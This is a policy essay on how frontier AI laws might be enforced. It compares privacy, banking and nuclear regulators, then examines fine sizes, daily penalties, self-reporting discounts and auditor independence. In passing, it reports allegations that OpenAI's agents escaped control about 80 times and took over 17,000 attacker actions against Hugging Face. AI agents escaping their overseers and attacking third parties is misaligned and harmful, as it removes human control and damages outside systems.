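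Voters had meanwhile approved a new agency, now called CalPrivacy. It gained enforcement powers in July 2023 but did not announce its first CCPA fine until March 2025, so it was hardly quicker to start enforcing the law.

| | Attorney general | CalPrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the CCPA since | July 2020 | July 2023 |
| Staff | A privacy unit within a department of about 6,100 positions | 53 positions in the year to June 2026, then nine more |
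| Budget for 2026–27 | $1.3 billion proposed for the whole department | $19.7 million |
| Known CCPA cases by November 2026 | At least 9 | At least 10 |
| Penalties in those cases | About $23 million | Just under $10 million |
| Related work | Other consumer protection cases | 17 actions against data brokers |

More than half of the attorney general's total came from General Motors, which agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million. Without that case, the two enforcers would have collected similar amounts.

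According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, announced investigations into connected cars in 2023. The next year, the *New York Times* reported that carmakers were sharing drivers' data with insurers. The attorney general and four district attorneys then investigated, with CalPrivacy's support, and found that General Motors had sold the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, even though its privacy policy said it did not sell such data. CalPrivacy was already investigating the industry when the newspaper story appeared, but it's unclear whether it would have uncovered the sales by itself.

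CalPrivacy's technical staff are easier to credit. Its enforcement team includes "research technologists", two of whom worked on its November 2026 cases against the car rental company Hertz and the clothing retailer Filson. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026) explains that advertising trackers on the websites of two Hertz brands appeared to be off already, but came back on if a customer closed the window without saving. Someone had to test the software to find this, because a lawyer reading Hertz's privacy policy would not have noticed it.

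The agency's orders were also detailed. Hertz must test its opt-out systems every quarter on several browsers and devices. Filson must stop sharing data with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). CalPrivacy's board issued both orders, whereas the General Motors settlement needed a judge's approval. But prosecutors can demand practical changes too, and General Motors agreed to delete most of its retained driving data and send its privacy assessments to the state.

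The number of cases somewhat overstates the agency's performance, because many of its data broker cases involve a simple failure to register. For example, it fined S&P Global $62,600 after an administrative error left the company unregistered, according to InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*. An AI office could bring many similarly easy cases without making any model safer, particularly one like New York's DIGIT, whose own penalties cover only registration and fees.

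Privacy enforcers face a much larger industry than AI enforcers do. CalPrivacy received 12,546 complaints between July 2023 and March 2026, while the two CCPA enforcers together had brought roughly a dozen cases (Macko, *Enforcement Update*, 2026). With five or ten frontier developers to watch, an office of the same size could examine each one every year. CalPrivacy did not set up a division to audit companies until 2026 (Cybersecurity Law Report, *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come*, 2026).

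### Ireland and the largest technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives each company that operates across the EU one lead authority, usually the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Many of the largest technology companies have theirs in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the important cases, and regulators elsewhere have to wait for its draft decisions.

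Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has sometimes taken years to decide complaints. On the day the GDPR took effect, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram were making people accept personalised advertising as part of the contract for using the service. The DPC decided the cases four and a half years later. Its draft had accepted that Meta, which owns both services, could in principle rely on the contract to justify the advertising, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, overruled it. The board had already made the DPC raise a fine on WhatsApp in 2021. It also told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data more widely. The DPC challenged that instruction in the EU's General Court and lost in January 2025.

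Critics say Ireland is protecting companies that provide many of its jobs and much of its tax revenue. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but also with an honest legal disagreement. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* puts its fines since 2018 at €4.04 billion, a total that a captured regulator would be unlikely to impose. However, the commission imposed some of that amount only because the European Data Protection Board insisted on it.

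Workload explains part of the delay. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). That left a gap of about 4,400 cases, even though, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, the staff had grown to 295 by the end of the year. According to the DPC's foreword to its annual report, many complainants used AI, which made their documents longer and more complicated. The DPC concluded only four large inquiries in 2025. One of them, about TikTok's transfers of data to China, led to an order to suspend the transfers and to nearly all of the year's fines.

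The EU responded with a new procedural regulation, adopted in November 2025. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case, or up to 27 months if the case is complex. These deadlines would be a great improvement for advertising disputes, but they may be too long for AI safety cases, because a frontier developer could release several generations of models in 15 months.

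The DPC has been faster when a company wanted to launch something. Euronews (2025) reports that in 2024 it ordered Meta to halt an AI tool because of concerns about training language models on Facebook and Instagram users' data. A company has a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions promptly before launch, but it benefits from delay once the product is earning money. This is a reason to give an AI regulator a role before release.

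A frontier AI regulator would receive few complaints from individuals, so it would not have the heavy caseload of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It would still face lawsuits like the DPC's, because all the companies concerned can afford to fight every decision, and the DPC reports that more of them now do. The EU's AI Act avoids relying on a lead authority in one member state for general-purpose models, because the European Commission supervises them directly. California is a closer parallel to Ireland, because most of the leading developers are based there and the state depends on their taxes. The European Data Protection Board can overrule the Irish regulator, which is a good argument for letting officials elsewhere act if California's do not.

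### Bank examiners who saw the problems

American bank supervisors already have most of the powers that advocates of an AI regulator want. Examiners can read a bank's internal records, question its staff, give it confidential ratings and order changes. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had roughly tripled in size in two years and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money once they learned of the losses. They took out $42 billion in one day.

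The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". They hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, but they had identified many of its problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement under which the bank would fix its risk management, but they never delivered it. The review also described a change in culture that put supervisors under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the industry's assets grew by 37%.

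The review also blamed a 2018 law, and the Federal Reserve's own rules under it, for lowering the requirements on banks of this size. But it conceded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases. The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself and had a motive to blame Congress, so that part of its account deserves some suspicion. Its criticism of its own supervisors is more credible, and American Action Forum does not dispute it.

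Congress had tried to prevent this sort of hesitation with a 1991 law that requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank did not trigger these steps in time, because accounting rules let it leave large losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital, and it therefore counted as well capitalised until the week it collapsed.

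Legislators writing AI laws could easily make the same mistake. A duty to act only on critical safety incidents, as the state laws define them, would probably not have required any action on the attack on Hugging Face. A better trigger would be a serious weakness that the company has left unfixed for too long.

Interest rate risk at a bank is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will help with a biological weapon. If bank examiners hesitated over bond losses that they could calculate, AI examiners may hesitate longer over an ambiguous laboratory test. However, AI officials could issue public warnings more freely. Bank supervisors have good reason to work quietly, because a public warning can start a run that destroys the bank. Warning the public about a model would rarely make it more dangerous, unless the warning revealed a weakness that attackers could use.

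### Nuclear inspectors

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it neglected safety because strict rules would slow the industry it was trying to build. In 1974, Congress split the agency in two and gave licensing and safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The split did not solve the problem by itself. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made a similar mistake. An NRC inspector and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer raised concerns, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential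 commission on the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude remained in the new regulator.

The NRC then expanded its resident inspector programme. Each site normally has at least two inspectors, who live nearby, work at the plant every day and have free access to the control room and records. The NRC also set up an office to study incidents across all plants, so that each could learn from near misses at the others. No American power reactor has suffered a core meltdown since. Better training and the industry's own inspection body, founded after the accident, deserve some of the credit, and nobody can say exactly how much the resident inspectors contributed.

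Resident inspectors can still fail to get a plant shut down. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse and drafted an order to close it for inspection by December 31. The company objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had by then gone more than 25 years without any duty to promote nuclear power, but its inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

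Many people make the opposite complaint, that strict NRC regulation nearly stopped reactor construction. American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s. Builders had to change designs during construction when rules changed, and applicants pay the NRC by the hour to review their plans, so a slow review costs them more. But utilities had begun cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive.

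Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 paper in *Joule* that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation probably caused some of the soft costs too, since stricter rules mean more supervision and repeated work. The charge against the NRC therefore looks partly right but often exaggerated.

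A legislature can separate safety regulation from the promotion of an industry, but later governments can weaken that separation, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows. A 2024 law required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

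Resident inspection would suit AI in that it would need few inspectors. The NRC needs over 100 to cover more than 50 sites, whereas two at each of ten frontier developers would make 20. California says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks, and an inspector inside the company might have asked about them. The inspector would need to be a strong engineer with access to the logs, because walking around the office would reveal very little.

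The comparison with nuclear regulation fails when it comes to the pace of change. A reactor stays in one place for decades and its design changes slowly, so an inspector can learn what normal operation looks like. An AI developer may change its models, safeguards and test environments within weeks. An 18-month licensing decision would be impractical for most models, and if AI rules delayed useful products as badly as critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allege it has, the delays would affect far more of the economy.

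### What the new AI offices have to work with

The offices that will enforce frontier AI laws are small beside any of these regulators.

| | Staff | Funding | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions proposed for SB 53 | $618,000 a year from general state funds | Earthquakes, fires and other emergencies |
| California Attorney General | 8 positions proposed for SB 53 | $2.2 million in the first year from general state funds | Most of the state's legal work |
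| New York's DIGIT | No headcount apparently published | Fees on large frontier developers | Part of the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, across all its work | Mainly the EU budget | Also promotes AI research and adoption |

The California figures come from the governor's budget request, described in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The emergency office's money is for setting up channels to receive incident reports and risk summaries. The same request would give the office slightly more than that, three positions and $668,000, to help local governments plan for evacuating pets. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving the request open, so the final amounts may differ.

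The ten SB 53 positions would together cost about a seventh of CalPrivacy's budget. That may be enough to read a few companies' published documents and bring an occasional lawsuit. It could not pay for a team able to test frontier models, because people with those skills could earn several times a state salary at the companies they would be testing. CalPrivacy also started small, with $5 million in 2020, according to Industry Insider's *State Privacy Agency Publishes First Annual Report*, and its budget has nearly quadrupled since.

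Fees can protect an office from annual budget cuts, but only if the legislature lets the office spend them. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget of more than $900 million from the companies it regulates. CalPrivacy gets 29% of its money from a data broker registry fund and 64% from general state funds (Chitambira, 2026, *Administrative & Budget Update*). Fees are riskier when an industry has only a handful of companies. If five developers paid for DIGIT and one moved its business out of New York, the others would have to pay more or the office would shrink. Each developer would know how much its departure would hurt the office. New York could reduce this risk by keeping a reserve or guaranteeing a minimum budget from taxes.

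Some staff at the EU AI Office enforce the AI Act while others support European AI companies and research. Congress separated these two roles for nuclear power in 1974. The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. Either regulator could still enforce the law firmly, and independence did not ensure firm enforcement at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But an official who has to decide whether to delay a launch because of a possible danger should not also be responsible for the industry's growth.

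Legislators have paid much less attention to what a regulator must do after it finds a danger. At both Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse, officials had the information and legal power to act but chose to wait. A statute could give a developer 30 days to fix a serious weakness. If the developer failed to do so, the regulator would have to order the repair or explain to the legislature in writing why it had not. The explanation could stay confidential until the weakness was fixed. A bank supervisor overseeing hundreds of institutions might struggle to meet such deadlines, but a regulator overseeing fewer than ten companies could manage. An official who feared the industry or the president might still send an explanation instead of ordering the repair.

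## How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can change a company's behaviour only if it costs the company more than complying would. If officials might never discover the violation, the fine has to be many times what the company saves by not complying.

### The basic rule

Gary Becker set out the economics of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell extended it in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a rule, and officials catch it and fine it *F* with probability *p*. On average, the violation earns the company *g − pF*. The fine therefore deters a company that cares only about money if *F* is greater than *g/p*.

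If skipping a safety test is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of punishment is one in ten, the fine has to be more than $500 million to deter the company. A fine of $60 million would leave it with an expected profit of $44 million, even though the fine is larger than the gain.

A gain of $50 million is plausible. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model raised a company's revenue by 5% from that level, a test that delayed its release by five or six days would cost the company about $50 million in sales. The company would have spent some of that money on running the model, but if it feared losing customers to a competitor, it might value the time even more.

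The probability *p* is lower than it may seem, because a company pays only if someone notices the violation, the attorney general decides to sue, and the state wins. If each of these had a 50% chance, *p* would be one in eight.

Becker pointed out that a higher fine costs the government almost nothing, whereas catching more violators takes inspectors and lawyers. Polinsky and Shavell explain why an enormous fine that officials rarely impose often fails, even though it would seem to be the cheapest policy. A company can't pay more than it has, which limits fines just as it limits damages. Courts sometimes punish innocent companies, and a larger fine increases the harm from that mistake. If minor and serious violations both carry the maximum fine, a company that has committed a minor one has no financial reason to avoid a serious one.

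Another approach is to base the fine on the harm instead of the gain, by dividing the expected harm by *p*. A company would then go ahead only when its gain exceeded the harm to everyone else. That makes sense for activities such as ordinary pollution, which society wants to limit but not abolish. It makes less sense for a duty to report incidents honestly, because the law has no reason to permit any lying. For such a duty, the fine should exceed *g/p*.

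### What the current maximums amount to

The table compares the main maximum penalties with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The last column gives the largest gain that each penalty could deter the company from pursuing if it had a one-in-ten chance of paying.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
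| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $300,000 |
| New York's original act, each later violation | $30 million | 4 hours | $3 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | Half a day | $9 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | About $2 billion | 11 days | About $200 million |

A single California penalty could not deter the $50 million violation even if the state caught every offender. The $90 million penalty would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 56%, and the EU's maximum penalty would do so if the chance were above about 2.5%.

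Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule, not on its revenue. A $1 million fine may be plenty for filing a form late when filing it on time would have cost $5,000, but it is far too small for skipping a test that would have delayed a launch.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and the EU's privacy law allows up to 4% or €20 million. A percentage cap rises with the company's turnover, while California's $1 million maximum will be worth less every year because the statute does not adjust it for inflation.

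However, the $2 billion figure assumes a full year of revenue at the rate of Anthropic's latest quarter. The AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the maximum for a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $170 million. A company growing this quickly could be fined based on a turnover much smaller than it had when it broke the rules. Basing the maximum on turnover in the year the Commission decides the case would fix this.

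### How violations add up

A low maximum per violation can still produce a large total if a court counts many violations. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the roughly 80 times OpenAI has reportedly lost control of its agents, each defendant would owe $200,000. But fifteen attorneys general, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cited Hugging Face's finding that the agents took more than 17,000 "attacker actions". If the court counted each of those, each defendant would owe more than $42.5 million. International Business Times UK reports that the complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for 100 more.

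The next table applies the same two counts to other laws. It is only an illustration, since many of these events would not violate every law listed.

| Penalty per violation | 80 violations | 17,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law: $2,500 | $200,000 | $42.5 million |
| Florida's consumer law: $10,000 | $800,000 | $170 million |
| SB 53: $1 million | $80 million | $17 billion |
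| New York from 2027: $1 million, then $3 million | $238 million | About $51 billion |

The Florida figure comes from the state's lawsuit over ChatGPT, which PPC Land (2026) covered. No court would impose the $51 billion, because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines and the frontier laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation. But the choice of what to count can change the total far more than the choice between a $1 million and a $3 million maximum.

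California courts have sometimes counted many violations in a single case. In 2022, an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted each misleading communication, such as a brochure, as a violation, which came to more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted everyone who had read a false claim about AI testing, OpenAI could owe much more than $42.5 million. The state would have to show how many people had read the claim, and the judge would have to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's wealth.

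SB 53 is harder to use this way, because a company usually publishes one framework and one report per model. If the company skipped a single test, the attorney general might be able to prove only one violation. The laws would be clearer if they specified that each model, each missed test or each day counts as a separate violation.

### New York's cuts and the proposed daily fines

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She and the lawmakers settled on $1 million and $3 million. Lawmakers introduced the amendment with the lower figures on January 6, 2026, less than three weeks after she signed the original act, and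 she signed the amendment in March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King called the resulting stakes "modest".

The original penalties were also low by the basic rule. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, a $30 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $3 million. The amendment made other changes that may matter as much, because they affected the chance of catching a violation.

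- The original let the attorney general read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended act includes no such right.
- Companies would have had to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. The amendment removed this duty.
- The original definition of a safety incident covered stolen model weights, and models acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be injured first.
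- The original banned only *knowingly* false or misleading statements. The amended act covers any materially false or misleading statement unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith, so the attorney general no longer has to prove that the company knew.

The last change makes punishment more likely and the other three make it less likely. The attorney general also lost an express right to seek an injunction under the act, although New York's general law against repeated fraud and illegality might let her ask for one.

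RAISE Act 2.0 would restore some of the lost deterrence by penalizing companies for each day a violation lasts. The maximum would be $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could therefore cost a company $90 million in 30 days. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported on November 2 that the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee.

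Daily fines partly make up for a low chance of discovery, because a violation that stays hidden longer costs more once it is found. A first violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Daily fines also give a company a reason to fix the problem quickly. New York's existing fine for failing to register is much smaller, at $1,000 a day. A full year of these fines would come to less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue, though Morrison Foerster notes that the company would also owe its unpaid fees.

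A daily fine still won't deter a violation that earns the company more each day than the fine. In the earlier example, releasing the model early was worth about $9 million a day, so even a company certain to pay $3 million a day would profit from doing it.

Apple's dispute with the Dutch competition authority shows this happening. In early 2022, the authority fined Apple €5 million a week for not giving dating apps enough freedom to use other payment systems. Apple took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. It paid for ten weeks, until the fines reached the €50 million maximum, and satisfied the authority only later that spring. The EU's Digital Markets Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, which for Apple is about $50 million a day. In June 2025, Apple changed its App Store rules the day before such penalties could begin, while continuing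 to dispute the EU decision in court. The two cases involved different laws, so comparing them is not a clean experiment, but both outcomes are what we would expect from the basic rule.

RAISE Act 2.0 should probably set its daily fine as a share of turnover too. It would need to specify when a violation ends. If a company released a model without running a test it had promised, the fine could run until it completed the test, until it withdrew the model, or for one day only.

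### What inspections and publicity have achieved

The formula treats a higher chance of punishment and a larger fine as interchangeable. Research on other industries suggests that inspections and publicity can achieve a lot even when fines are small, but the results depend on what officials do with their findings.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, examined workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, sales or the companies'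 chances of survival.

Because the agency chose which workplaces to inspect at random, the inspections almost certainly caused the improvement. Fines for ordinary workplace violations are often only a few thousand dollars, so fear of a large penalty probably doesn't fully explain it. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers had missed or neglected. An inspector at an AI developer might help in the same way, for example by noticing that nobody was reading the alerts from a test environment.

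From 2009, the US workplace safety agency normally issued a press release when the fines from an inspection exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cut-off, which were much alike apart from the press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

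Publicity costs the government very little, but frontier AI laws make limited use of it. Lawsuits and the developers' own frameworks are public, but incident reports are confidential, and the yearly summaries in California and New York must be anonymous. Legislators could require officials to name a company once they had confirmed a violation and the company had fixed any weakness that attackers could exploit. The effect would probably be smaller than in Johnson's study, because every frontier developer already follows news about the others, while a factory owner may learn about enforcement from a local newspaper.

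An experiment in Gujarat, India, had a less encouraging result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 960 industrial plants to receive extra inspections, which roughly doubled how often inspectors visited them. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants only slightly improved their compliance.

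One reason was that the regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, so an ordinary violator had little to fear from a second visit. The extra inspections were also random, whereas the regulator was good at picking out the dirtiest plants. The researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

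The different results in California and Gujarat are a reason not to judge an AI regulator by how often it inspects. In the basic rule, *p* is the chance of punishment, and an inspection that leads to no punishment does not raise it. Careful targeting matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator could inspect all the large developers every year. But it would still have to choose which models and safeguards to examine, and its staff should be free to follow their suspicions.

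### What large fines have done to technology companies

The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 was by far the largest any government had imposed for a privacy violation. The commission alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data. The fine was about 9% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

Facebook's share price rose when the amount of the fine leaked. Investors had already expected a fine of up to $5 billion, so they may only have been relieved that the case was ending. But they are very unlikely to have thought the settlement would threaten the business. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against it, objected that the commission had not shown that the fine exceeded what Facebook gained from the violations. That comparison is the right test, but regulators seldom publish it.

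In May 2023, the commission accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order that accompanied the fine. Meta rejected the accusation. If the commission was right, even a $5 billion fine did not secure full compliance.

States have also obtained large sums. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition on users' photos without proper consent. The Texas law caps penalties at $25,000 per violation, but the state alleged billions of violations. The next year, Google agreed to pay Texas nearly as much in a group of privacy cases. An attorney general can therefore win a penalty large enough to matter to a large company, if the law lets the state count each person affected as a separate violation.

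These cases provide weaker evidence than the inspection studies, because nobody can observe what Meta would have done without the fine. Large fines may also have deterred violations by other companies, which these cases would not show. The cases do show that a record fine can be too small. The European Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019, although a court later annulled one of the fines. In 2025 it fined Google another €2.95 billion for its conduct in online advertising.

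### Whether large fines discourage disclosure

Frontier AI laws rely heavily on companies to record and report their own failures. Opponents of large fines worry that a company facing a $500 million penalty will stop looking for problems or fail to report those it finds. OpenAI itself supplied the count of more than 80 incidents that California's attorney general then publicly used against it, and another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

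The formula shows that this worry is reasonable. If officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden violation and the fine is $500 million, staying silent costs the company $50 million on average. Reporting costs the full $500 million, and raising the fine widens the gap.

The fine should be lower for a violation that the company reports promptly, an approach Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company gains $50 million from a violation that has a 10% chance of being detected. If the fine is $600 million for a hidden violation and $55 million for a reported one, staying silent costs $60 million on average, so the company saves money by reporting. The $55 million fine is also more than the company gained, so it still has a reason not to break the rule.

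The US Justice Department has used a stronger version of this since 1993, guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because cartel members feared that another would confess first. An AI developer that hides an incident has no partners who might confess first, but its employees could report it, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

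A discount for self-reporting gives companies little reason to report unless the full penalty is high. With California's $1 million maximum and the same one-in-ten chance of being caught, reporting would save a company money only if the reduced fine were below $100,000. Neither California's penalty clause nor New York's mentions self-reporting, though a court could treat it as relevant to severity. An express discount would be better because a company has to decide whether to report before it knows if a court will reduce its fine.

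Lower fines would not remove the whole problem. OpenAI faces only $2,500 per violation in California, and bad publicity and the prospect of a court order probably worry it much more. Setting minimum contents for frameworks, as in the FRONTIER Act, would answer the related objection that large fines make companies promise less in them better than lowering fines would.

### Court orders and personal liability

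Some sanctions don't set a price for breaking the law. If California won the court order it wants and OpenAI ignored it, the judge could hold the company in contempt and keep increasing the pressure until it complied. An order can also require regular reports, which make later violations easier to discover.

Courts can make a company surrender its profits from a violation, as California has also requested. Deterrence requires a penalty on top of that, because a company with a one-in-ten chance of having to give back $50 million still expects to keep $45 million.

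A more severe order would take away the product. New York's new law on companion chatbots for children lets the attorney general seek to have a chatbot shut down and data destroyed, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the state's frontier law, which provides for neither remedy. The Federal Trade Commission went further in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. Losing a model that cost billions of dollars to train would hurt a frontier developer far more than any fine available in the United States, so a judge would be reluctant to order it except for a very serious violation.

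The formula also does not account for who pays a company's fine. Shareholders pay it, while the executive who decided to skip the test may already have received a bonus for the launch. Making executives answerable is meant to correct this.

RAISE Act 2.0 would have a senior officer certify each company's filings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has imposed a similar requirement in America since 2002, making chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years, but prosecutors have rarely brought such cases. The first chief executive they tried under the act, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 despite a huge accounting fraud at his company. Certification may still be useful because it makes executives question their staff before they sign. The 2019 Facebook order also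 required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complied.

Florida went beyond certification on June 1, 2026, when its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. The complaint seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not the testing of frontier models, and the state would have to prove what Altman himself knew and did.

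It is easier to justify holding executives personally liable for concealing a safety failure than for the failure itself. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission by concealing a data breach that affected 57 million people, and he was later sentenced to probation. If every accident could ruin the person in charge of safety, good candidates would refuse the job, and those who took it might avoid requesting tests that could have alarming results. A law that punished executives only for signing certificates they knew were false or for deliberately concealing failures would avoid most of that problem. It should also forbid companies to reimburse executives for their fines, since shareholders would otherwise end up paying them.

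## Whether auditors paid by the audited firm report honestly

Independent audits make punishment more likely only if auditors report what they find. Under Illinois's SB 315 and most rival proposals, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have tested how honestly the auditors report.

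### The auditor's conflict of interest

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a frontier developer and discovers that the developer skipped a laboratory test it had promised. The auditor may lose the contract if it reports this, while keeping quiet hurts it only if somebody else finds out and blames the auditor. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again next year.

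An auditor can favor the firm that pays it without lying. It can examine fewer records, accept a weak excuse, or decide that a missing test was not a "material" deviation, the only kind SB 315 requires it to describe.

Auditors paid by the firms they audit still have a reason to protect their reputations, since nobody would trust an auditor known for approving everything. This is a good defense of the arrangement when a company buys an audit to convince investors or customers. It is weaker when the law requires the audit, because the company may then prefer the cheapest auditor whose report the law accepts.

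### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence comes from a second randomised experiment in Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

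Judging by what plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

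The study covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
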